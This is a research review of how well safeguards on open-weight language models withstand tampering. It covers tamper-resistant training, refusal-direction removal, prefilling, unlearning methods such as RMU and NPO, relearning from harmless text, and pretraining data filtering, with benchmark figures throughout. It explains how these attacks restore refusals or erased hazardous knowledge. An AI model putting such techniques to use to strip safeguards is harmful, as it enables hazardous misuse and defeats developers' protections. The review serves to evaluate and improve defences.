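The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores after malicious attacks.

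| Defence | Idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Limit what one harmful training step can achieve | Within 0.04 of no defence on Llama Instruct and Qwen |
| CRL | Group the activations for harmful requests together | Same as Booster |
| RSN-Tune | Retrain only the units that respond to harmful requests | Same as Booster |
| SDD | Teach fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Same as Booster |
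| TAR | Train against simulated fine-tuning | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama Instruct, no effect on the other two |
| T-Vaccine | Disturb activations during safety training | At least 0.70 on Llama, where MMLU-Pro fell below 0.10 |
| CTRL | Rewrite the training data in more predictable language | Same as T-Vaccine |

A rebuilt defence may be worse than the original. Hossain and colleagues checked their versions against published results, and some did not match. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in their checks, even with its developers' code. Models trained with CTRL lost ability, but so did models trained on the same data without it, so the data or the settings were probably at fault. These results are therefore weaker evidence against the ideas than against the defences as their developers described them.

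Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. The researchers first tuned the defences against this attack. With tuned Booster, the score after the attack was 0.07 on Qwen3 8B and 0.41 on Llama 3 8B, down from 0.56 on both. With a simplified version of TAR, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defences scored 0.82 or more. The weak attack resembles a company training on data that happens to include a few harmful examples, but someone with a private copy has no reason to dilute the harmful data.

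### Attacks without any fine-tuning

TamperBench's nine attacks do not include refusal-direction removal, which edits out the internal signal behind refusals. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues used this attack and prefilling against TAR and SEAM, the latter of which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. They trained both defences themselves on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while its developers had used 64, so their version may be weaker than the original.

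Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate before and after refusal-direction removal, for three collections of harmful requests.

| Requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% to 85% | 2% to 73% | 5% to 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% to 97% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% to 97% | 1% to 93% | 29% to 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection on two of the three collections. TAR resisted the attack better, but the exact figures are uncertain because elsewhere in the paper the same full search against TAR succeeds on 68% of AdvBench requests and 77% of HarmBench requests, and Kuo and colleagues don't explain the difference. TAR's resistance also varied between model families. On BeaverTails, the attack on TAR succeeded 16% of the time with a small Llama model and 76% with a small Gemma model.

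On these 8-billion-parameter models, prefilling alone raised the attack success rate by at most nine percentage points. It had a larger effect on some smaller models, such as a small Qwen model with SEAM, where success on BeaverTails rose from 1% to 34%. The researchers used the same generic opening for every request and did not try to improve it. This part of the test probably understates the danger, because Struppek and colleagues reached close to 100% on most open-weight models by trying many openings.

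The percentages in the table are based on 96 attempts per request, each using a different edited version of the model. The researchers made each version by removing the refusal direction at one of 32 stages of the computation, at one of three strengths. They counted a request as answered if any version answered it. The success rate was lower with fewer attempts, chosen at random.

| Attempts per request | SEAM, AdvBench | TAR, BeaverTails |
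|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 16% | 12% |
| 10 | 28% | 15% |
| 20 | 49% | 19% |
| 96 | 96% | 26% |

If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 56% of the time, and at least one of 96 would succeed 98% of the time. SEAM's results are close to these figures, so at least one edit works for nearly every request. For TAR, an independent 5% chance per attempt would mean 99% success after 96 attempts, but the actual figure is 26%. Most of the successful attempts against TAR must come from the same minority of requests, while no edit in the search works for the rest.

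An attacker can test edits beforehand instead of choosing them at random. Kuo and colleagues tried the edits on a separate set of requests and kept the most successful. The best edit then worked on 84% of the AdvBench requests against SEAM. Against TAR, the best edit worked on only 6% of the BeaverTails requests and the best ten on 15%, so preparation helped far less.

The edits did little further damage to knowledge. On the MMLU exam, the SEAM model's score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, and the TAR model's rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. The defences themselves had done more damage, since the model without them scored 68.0%.

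### Why a defence can stop one attack and miss another

TAR and SEAM both constrain what happens when someone trains the model on harmful text. Refusal-direction removal instead edits the weights directly, with no training steps. The resulting weights may be ones that the defender's simulated attacks never produced, and neither defence specifies how the model should behave with them. Once refusal is removed, nothing else prevents the model from giving harmful information it still contains.

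Kuo and colleagues tried to close this gap with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, ART rehearses an attack during training, but it uses a different attack, which removes the refusal direction. ART finds the stage at which this removal would most increase the likelihood of harmful answers, and makes that edit to a copy of the model. It then works out which change to the copy would make harmful answers less likely, and applies that change to the original. A second part of the training preserves ordinary refusals.

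They tested several combinations on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with BeaverTails requests.

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of refusal-direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART alone made the model harder to edit but no harder to fine-tune. TAR with ART gave some protection against both attacks, though the more successful attack still worked on two thirds of requests. TAR's figure for refusal-direction removal is 83% in this test and 26% in the earlier one, which may be because the tests used different judges. SEAM's poor result against fine-tuning is consistent with the mathematics of its loss, because 90% of the attacker's data was harmless text, which works against the intended self-destruction.

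After ART, a small Gemma model refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Kuo and colleagues developed ART themselves, so its results still need the kind of independent test that they ran on TAR and SEAM.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the same case with three other models: Qwen3.5 9B, a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM 1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. One attack removed the refusal direction, and the other combined malicious standing instructions with prefilling. Harmful answers increased substantially, and the paper recommends testing models against changes to the prompt, the activations and the weights before release.

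*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) qualifies the result for SafeLM. It compared seven versions of safety-pretrained models with three ordinary open-weight models, before and after refusal-direction removal. Models whose only safety measure was refusal were the most fragile, while those whose pretraining combined filtered data, rewritten text and special labels kept part of their resistance. A model can become much more harmful under attack and still resist the attack better than one with refusal training alone.

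Defences against fine-tuning can fail in a similar way when the attacker changes only the fine-tuning procedure. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences and found that developers had mostly tested them against a fixed procedure that ignored the defence. They then attacked six of the defences with a procedure designed to exploit the weaknesses the 15 had in common. The share of harmful answers rose by 20 to 74 percentage points, while average scores on four ability tests mostly stayed within a few points of their previous level. The defences that failed included Booster and SDD, which had also failed in TamperBench.

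Zloczower and colleagues think these defences fail because each controls only a region around the released weights, or the particular path its developer expects the attacker to take. The harmful ability still exists elsewhere, and an attacker can look for another way to reach it. They believe this also applies to TAR and SEAM, which were not among the six defences they attacked. They conjecture that any defence which only blocks access to an ability will eventually fail against an adaptive attacker, though breaking six defences supports this without proving it.

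### Measuring the whole course of an attack

Most tests compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which hides how long the safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead measured 11 models every 100 steps during attacks of 500 steps. At step t they calculated

tamper resistance score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t).

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the sum of this score over the whole attack. On the scale of the published results, it is effectively the average score during the attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps therefore does better than one that fails at step 50, even if they end up equally unsafe.

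| Model | Tamper resistance integral |
|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while training it to behave safely, scored only 0.005 higher than a model without an added defence. Each test used 100 questions, so that difference could easily be chance. The undefended model was also a slightly newer Llama. TAR came last of 11 models, although the paper's text gives its score as 0.161. TAR's average safety was 0.917 and its average capability was 0.144.

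The TAR model's safety score of 0.917 means it got only about 8% of the biology questions right, when guessing would give 25%. It probably often failed to produce a usable answer, which the formula counts as safety. Multiplying by capability prevents such a model from ranking highly, but a broken model and a dangerous one can still get the same score. A model that guesses on every test scores about 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19. A capable model that gets 70% of the hazardous questions and 63% of the others right scores 0.30 × 0.63, which is also 0.19.

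Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models didn't decline steadily and sometimes recovered for a while during an attack. An attacker can save a copy of the model every few steps and keep the best one. The average over the attack helps estimate how long a safeguard delays someone, but the best copy, which TamperBench tries to find, matters more to an attacker who has time.

### From thousands of steps to a few hundred

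According to the review by Casper and colleagues, developers have reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but outside testers could confirm only several hundred. Developers have to choose their test attacks before anyone else has studied the defence. In TAR's original biology test, 20 of the 28 attacks applied the same method to the same text with different settings. The two add-on attacks that broke the defence together carried only 7% of the weight in the average.

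Running an attack only once can also be misleading. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the TAR developers' attacks five times each, with the training examples in different orders. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the score on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. In the repeated runs, each attack's best score was above 60%, close to the original model's score.

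Qi and colleagues also found why the attacks sometimes failed. TAR produced extremely large gradients in the first few steps, which probably changed the attacker's copy so much that it stopped working properly. When the researchers changed the attack to avoid this instability, it recovered most of the knowledge every time. A report that TAR withstood 1,000 steps can therefore mean that the attack went wrong almost immediately and the remaining steps added nothing. In that case the number of steps is a poor measure of the work needed to break the defence, because an attacker would restart with different settings instead of continuing.

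The outside figures also leave out some of the attacker's work. A successful run in TamperBench took at most 1,024 steps, but a full search of 40 trials could use up to about 41,000. A defence that forces an attacker to search makes more work for at least the first person to break it, but anyone who learns which settings worked can skip the search. Refusal-direction removal takes no fine-tuning steps, so a count of steps doesn't measure resistance to it.

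### What the benchmarks leave out

TamperBench covers only safeguards that make a model refuse. Hossain and colleagues say their software could also test models that lack the relevant knowledge, but they left such models out. StrongREJECT would be a poor test for them anyway, because a person with internet access can answer most of its questions. Kuo and colleagues likewise measured willingness to answer. TamperTest does measure hazardous knowledge, but its 11 models don't include the filtered ones that O'Brien and colleagues trained. A high success rate in these tests is therefore no evidence of how an attacker would fare against a model that never learned the subject.

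The models are also small by current standards. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, is about 14 times as large as the largest model in TamperBench. A search with 40 fine-tuning runs would be much more expensive at that size, and so would adding a defence like TAR, which simulates attacks throughout training. None of the ten developers whose 2025 documentation Casper and colleagues read mentioned using tamper-resistant training, so outsiders may have had no frontier-size model of this kind to test.

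## Unlearning and how quickly the knowledge returns

Unlearning is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a virus more harmful, so that an attacker who gets past every refusal still gets no useful answer. Li and colleagues argued for it in 2024 as a safeguard for closed models, where the provider keeps the weights. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model, and in most published tests a small amount of retraining has restored most of the knowledge.

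### How RMU scrambles hazardous knowledge

The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from the same paper as the WMDP test. It needs a "forget set" of hazardous text, such as research papers on the biology that WMDP covers, and a "retain set" of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. RMU fine-tunes the model to minimise

L = average of |M_new(x_f) − c × u|² + α × average of |M_new(x_r) − M_old(x_r)|².

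Here x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. M_new and M_old are the activations of the new and original models at one chosen layer (a stage of the computation). The direction u is random but fixed, c sets how far along it the target lies, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part pushes the activations for all hazardous text toward the same meaningless target, while the second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

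Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (2, 1) for a hazardous sentence and (1, 3) for a harmless one, and the target c × u is (6, 8). Before training, the first part of the loss is (2 − 6)² + (1 − 8)², or 65, and the second is 0. Training moves (2, 1) toward (6, 8) while penalizing changes to (1, 3). If it succeeds, the later layers receive (6, 8) for every hazardous sentence, so their input no longer distinguishes one from another. RMU doesn't retrain the later layers, so they keep whatever they store about the subject.

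In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki and colleagues tested the published RMU version of Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model. RMU had lowered the model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but its score on the general exam MMLU only from 58.1% to 57.1%. When the RMU model detects a hazardous subject, it tends to write gibberish.

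An early version of the method, called CUT, pushed activations away from those of an expert and toward those of a novice, instead of toward a random target. It lowered the biology score of the larger Yi 34B from 76.3% to 30.9%, and its MMLU score from 72.9% to 69.0%. The largest losses in general knowledge were in neighbouring subjects such as introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues had also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Scores on these were similar to those on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the method affected more than the published test.

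CUT also passed two early robustness tests, neither of which changed the model's weights. A simple program that tried to read the answers from the model's activations did little better than guessing. An automated jailbreak search got only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours, although it had broken the original model in under 50 steps.

### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

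Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, applies a similar idea to harmful answers of all kinds. RMU's random target takes a lot of tuning, so circuit breaking instead turns the activations for harmful text at right angles to their original direction. Its loss on harmful text is

max(0, cosine of the angle between the new and the original activations).

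If the original activations are (3, 4) and the new ones are (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and training stops pushing them apart. A second loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values, and its weight grows during training.

A model that refuses a request never writes the harmful answer, so it would have nothing to scramble. The researchers therefore deleted the requests from many training examples and kept only the harmful answers. The resulting model can stop partway through an answer that a jailbreak or prefilling has started. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, circuit breaking cut the success rate of prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3%, while the model's conversation score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10.

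The developers had also tried an attack that adjusts the numbers the model converts a prompt into, and it succeeded 9.6% of the time. A month later, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and succeeded 100% of the time (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*).

Latent adversarial training works by rehearsal. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part f, which turns text x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. Each round of training has two moves:

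1. Find a small disturbance δ that makes g(f(x) + δ) as likely as possible to give the harmful answer.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model gives the harmless answer despite δ.

A jailbreak works by changing the model's activations, so training the model to resist such changes may also stop jailbreaks nobody has thought of yet. During training, the researchers disturbed the activations at four layers spread evenly through the model. They also added this training to RMU and two other unlearning methods, and reported that an attacker then needed substantially more examples to restore the knowledge.

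RMU, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training change how a model processes or responds to hazardous text, without necessarily deleting the facts it has stored. An attacker may therefore be able to reverse the change without supplying those facts again.

### Ten harmless examples

Łucki and colleagues compared RMU with another unlearning method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from hazardous answers. As a baseline, they gave a third copy of Zephyr 7B ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. They then fine-tuned small add-ons to each model on 5 to 1,000 examples. Some examples came from the forget set, and others came from harmless biology texts or Wikipedia.

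| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 harmless biology examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing internal directions, without fine-tuning | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The original model scored 64.4%, so five hazardous examples restored about 94% of what RMU had removed. Ten harmless examples restored almost as much and lowered the MMLU score by less than two points. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three models recovered fully. RMU was easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on. NPO was harder to undo, but it had also lowered the MMLU score by six points.

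The attack in the last row resembles refusal-direction removal, except that the researchers found a separate direction at each layer by comparing the unlearned model with the original. It changes only the activations, so the knowledge it brings back must still have been in the weights. In another attack, they found the weights that seemed to suppress the knowledge, 0.9% of the total for RMU. Deleting these raised the score to 54.0%.

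These scores are based on the option to which the model gives the highest probability, so a model can score well even if it can't write a sensible sentence. An optimised opening text raised RMU's score to 53.9%, but the openings that worked best on the test didn't always enable the model to hold a conversation. Other openings restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. The scores may therefore overstate how much these attacks help an attacker who wants long explanations.

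### Relearning from public articles

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested unlearned models on written answers. They found public articles on the topics of 15 WMDP questions and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background based on the articles. They made sure that this text didn't directly answer any test question. After fine-tuning the unlearned models on it, they asked 70 WMDP questions without the multiple-choice options, and a language model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

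The judge rated how relevant and useful an answer seemed, which isn't the same as checking it in a laboratory. The original Zephyr 7B scored 5.92. Unlearning with a small add-on lowered the score to 1.67 with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make hazardous text less likely, and to 1 with NPO. Relearning raised these scores to 5.2 and 5.08. In another test, where unlearning could change all the weights, relearning raised a gradient-ascent model's score from 1.27 to 6.2. With RMU, the knowledge returned easily on multiple-choice questions, but the researchers couldn't get the model to complete sentences properly.

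To see why harmless text can have this effect, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to memorise lists of names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony". They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Then they retrained it on the text only as far as "Anthony", leaving out "Mark". When the pair had occurred seven times in each list, the model produced it for 8% of test prompts after 7 retraining steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With three occurrences, the rate after 17 steps was 23%, and with one it was zero. Unlearning had made both names unlikely but left the link between them, so restoring one also restored the other.

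More training doesn't always help the attacker. In a separate test with invented authors, Hu and colleagues found that the attack became less successful after about 40 training steps. The attack was also harder when the developer had trained the model further from its original state.

Researchers disagree about what makes harmless text effective at restoring erased knowledge. Hu and colleagues stress how closely the text relates to the erased subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the subject plays a limited role and that similar sentence structure matters more. If so, developers could make unlearning more durable by varying the wording of the forget set, which the paper reports consistently suppressed relearning from harmless text. Some erased facts may be recoverable without retraining. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered erased facts without giving the model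 any new knowledge. For most of the tested models, five unlearning methods, including RMU, left more erased knowledge recoverable through questions that required several steps of reasoning than through direct ones.

### Sixteen steps against eight methods

Che and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then tested the results with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The fine-tuning attacks trained the model on hazardous biology papers, harmless biology papers or Wikipedia text, and none used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. The table shows WMDP biology scores for seven of the methods, with the score after the strongest attack of each type.

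| Method | Before attacks | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Circuit breaking had the best balance of unlearning and general ability before the attacks. Prompts recovered almost none of the lost score, but tampering recovered about 90% of it. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU didn't help in this test, although its developers had reported slower relearning. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Only TAR resisted, but its conversation score had fallen from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

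### Has the model forgotten, or is it hiding the answer?

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that shows whether an attack uncovered knowledge still in the model's weights or taught it to the model. The test starts from a strict definition of erasure. If a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should look no different than if the true year had been 1949. Anyone who can work out the year from the weights has shown that the information is still there.

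The test uses facts that nobody can infer from one another. A developer unlearns all of them, and the attacker retrains the model on some and tests it on the rest. Say there are 1,000 facts, each with a four-option question. The attacker trains on 800 and keeps 200 for the test. The results might look like this:

| Model | Correct out of 200, before retraining | Correct out of 200, after retraining |
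|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 160 |
| Unlearned, with the facts hidden | 56 | 150 |
| Unlearned, with the facts erased | 50 | 52 |
| Never learned the facts | 50 | 52 |

The 800 training facts contain no information about the other 200. If retraining on the 800 raises the score on the 200 from 56 to 150, the extra correct answers must have come from knowledge still in the weights. The retraining has undone suppression that covered all 1,000 facts. A model that had lost the 200 facts would still be guessing, which gives about 50 correct answers, usually between 38 and 62.

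Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. This recovery rate is 150/160, or 94%, for the hidden facts. For the erased facts it is 52/160, or 33%, even though nothing came back, because some guesses are right by chance. Subtracting the 50 correct guesses expected by chance from each score gives 91% for the hidden facts and 2% for the erased facts.

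The researchers tried to make Llama 3 8B unlearn facts with RMU, with a form of gradient ascent, and with training on wrong answers. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts for up to six passes and tested it on 157 others. The facts came from datasets that included the years of historical events and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. When unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%, retraining recovered at least 88% of the knowledge from pretraining. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. RMU with extreme settings left the model guessing on ordinary questions, yet retraining still restored much of its accuracy on the historical dates.

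The never-learned model in the last row of the example is an essential control. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that fine-tuning on facts about some invented people significantly raised accuracy on questions about others, which should have been impossible. The model may have learned the question format or how to spot likely answers. If the never-learned model in the example had reached 80 correct answers, only the gap between 80 and 150 would be evidence of hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger ran such a control with randomly generated birthdays, and a model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2%.

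Recovery also depended on how the model had learned the knowledge. The researchers had to teach the model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning before unlearning them. Two of the three methods then had recovery rates below 35%, far lower than for knowledge from pretraining. Tests that use invented facts may therefore make a method look more durable than it would be on real chemistry or biology.

A low score after retraining doesn't prove that the facts are gone. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some wouldn't help recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model by hiding some birthdays and keeping similar ones, but retraining still raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. The test also works only for separate facts. It can't show whether a developer has removed a skill such as programming, because practice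 on one part of a skill helps with the rest.

### Methods that claim to last

Since 2025, researchers have designed several unlearning methods to withstand relearning. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) combined NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes in any direction leave the unlearning intact. The paper reports much better resistance to relearning.

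In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues tested this method against older ones on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained each model on WMDP's biology material at five step sizes and counted the steps until it scored above 60%. The table omits the smallest step size, at which none of the four unlearned models passed 60% within 510 steps on every run.

| Model | Score before the attack | Average steps to pass 60% |
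|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 10 to 30 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 23 to 33 |
| RMU | 26% | 23 to 40 |
| NPO | 28% | 40 to 66 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation | 28% | 43 to 73 |

The new method lasted about twice as long as RMU but only slightly longer than plain NPO. The attack trained the models on material from the test itself, and even the model without unlearning gained 12 points. The step counts therefore measure how fast a model reaches a given score, not how much hidden knowledge it still had. By the same measure, a different model whose developers had filtered its training data needed 126 steps at the largest step size, compared with 23 for circuit breaking.

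Two other papers are less favourable to sharpness-aware unlearning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained such a model on unrelated facts, and the model's score on the erased material rose back to 58%. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that the model's usefulness tends to fall to near zero if the unlearning runs too long. Both papers present competing methods, so their developers had a reason to look for weaknesses in this one.

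JensUn, the competing method in *Unlearning That Lasts*, did well in a version of the hidden-or-erased test. The researchers trained the model on two of five erased topics and asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Storing the weights with less precision also brought nothing back. People often do this to fit a model on a home computer, and it has undone some other unlearning methods. These results are promising, but they come from the method's own developers.

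*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers an explanation for why most unlearning methods fail. Its researchers ran unlearning 50 times and followed each run with the same fine-tuning attack. Unlearning that took place before the model's performance on ordinary text began to decline survived the attack, while most of what came later was reversed. A rise of just 0.1% in the loss on ordinary text could be enough to make the unlearning reversible. If other researchers confirm this, developers could use such side effects as an early warning that unlearning may not last.

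The evidence for the newest methods also comes from their developers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) introduces Minor Component Unlearning and reports that less knowledge returned than with earlier methods in Deeb and Roger's test. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) presents FRP, the method from which the least erased content was recovered when the attacker trained on a mixture of erased and ordinary material. Its main results concern facts about invented authors, the kind of knowledge that Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

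In *Distance Is Not Enough*, some models recovered little of the erased content after training on ordinary text alone, but recovered most of it once the attacker added some of that content to the training data. A developer who tests only with ordinary text could miss this weakness and release such a model as safe.

### When slower recovery is worth having

Defenders of unlearning can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect, and Deeb and Roger themselves note that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach. Whether slower recovery makes it hard enough depends on who does the retraining and what each step costs.

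Durable unlearning helps most when the model stays on the provider's servers. A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can limit the number of steps, inspect the training data and test the result. If recovery takes 1,000 steps instead of 20, the company has more chances to stop it. Li and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, giving the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the full one. Durable unlearning would also help honest users of open-weight models, who might otherwise restore hazardous knowledge by accident. The ten harmless examples that undid RMU could easily turn up in a biology company's own training data.

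The delays measured so far are too short to stop someone who holds the weights and wants to recover the knowledge. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps cost tens of dollars. At $10 per thousand steps, the 73 steps in Rosati's test would cost less than a dollar, and a defence would have to last a million steps to cost the attacker $10,000.

If fine-tuning restores the unlearned knowledge only when the training text is hazardous, a shortage of such text could be a more serious obstacle. But the forget set for WMDP's biology questions consists of published research papers, so an attacker can find suitable text on those subjects in a library. For subjects whose key documents are secret or scattered, the attacker might have to assemble the missing knowledge first. That would be a real gain over refusal training, provided that the knowledge has actually been removed from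 the weights. Some researchers try to ensure this by training a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs.

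## Filtering the training data: the Deep Ignorance experiment

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of merely hidden knowledge, because the model never trains on the relevant documents. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering withstands fine-tuning. They come mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch on the same data with different amounts of filtering, and attacked them for longer than earlier researchers had attacked other safeguards. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, while those in similar studies of filtering at the time had fewer than 2 billion.

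### A word list and a classifier

The researchers wanted to remove the kind of biology that WMDP covers. The WMDP team had collected 24,453 research papers on these hazardous subjects and 66,360 on general biology, so the researchers could build a filter from examples.

The filter's first stage is a word list. A language model extracted specialised terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers and then checked each term for relevance. The researchers kept only the terms that occurred often enough in hazardous papers compared with general biology papers, which left 6,178. This stage flags every document that contains at least two of them. It is a plain text search, so it takes little compute and runs on ordinary processors. It flagged 8.42% of the main pretraining data, or roughly 34.5 million of about 410 million web documents.

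The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a flagged document is hazardous. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. They set it to reject any document that scored above about 1%, because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones.

The word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Hazardous documents are much rarer on the web than in those tests, so the share of false alarms in the training data was probably higher. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a news report about oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament. It also removed summaries of research on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, whose loss might matter to medical users.

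The study focuses on two versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the word list throughout training. The weak filter also uses only the word list in the main stage, but adds the classifier in annealing, a shorter final stage of pretraining with more scientific and instructional text. The strong filter removed 9.36% of the annealing documents, and the weak filter removed 4.96%.

Filtering all the data with both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training a model, and about half of that went into generating extra examples for the classifier. The share of chip time was larger. The filtering run occupied 80 Nvidia H100 processors for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 needed to train one model. Both figures can be right if the filtering used the chips inefficiently. A developer can reuse the filtered data for any number of models.

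The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text), with 500 billion in the main stage and 50 billion in annealing. For the filtered models, they repeated some documents to reach the same total. Training one model took about five days on 128 H100s. They didn't train the models to act as assistants or to refuse requests, so refusals can't explain any low score on hazardous biology.

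### A test that models can pass by guessing

A filtered model may still score well on WMDP if the answer options reveal which one is correct. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this by showing three other language models the four options for each biology question without the question itself. The models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If they had guessed independently, they would all have been right on about 20. The researchers removed these 405 questions, which left 868. The published scores imply that the models averaged about 30% on the remaining questions without seeing them, so the correction removed most of the clues but perhaps not all.

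A second version of the test hides the options from the model, so it can't compare them or rule out the odd one. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. This version has 1,076 questions because the researchers left out 197 that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer.

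Filtering might also have removed exam-style text and left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. The researchers checked this by training the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice examples, after removing those the word list flagged. Both models gained about two points on the corrected test, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

### Scores before any attack

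| Model | Corrected multiple choice | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance with the options hidden, but not on the multiple-choice version, where the strong filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance and the weak filter about half. The filtered models may have used remaining clues or ruled out wrong answers with ordinary biology, but they may also have learned some of the subject from documents that the filter missed. The version with hidden options is harder for every model, so a score near chance on it is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, scored 64.6% on the corrected multiple-choice test and 46.3% with the options hidden.

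The general tests cover academic subjects, everyday physical reasoning, plausible continuations of a situation, and predicting the last word of a passage. The model with the weak filter has a higher average almost entirely because it scored seven points above the unfiltered model on the last-word test. Without that test, the averages are 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 59.2% with the weak filter and 58.3% with the strong one. Filtering therefore did little harm to general ability on these measures. The researchers' claim that they saw no loss applies to subjects outside biology.

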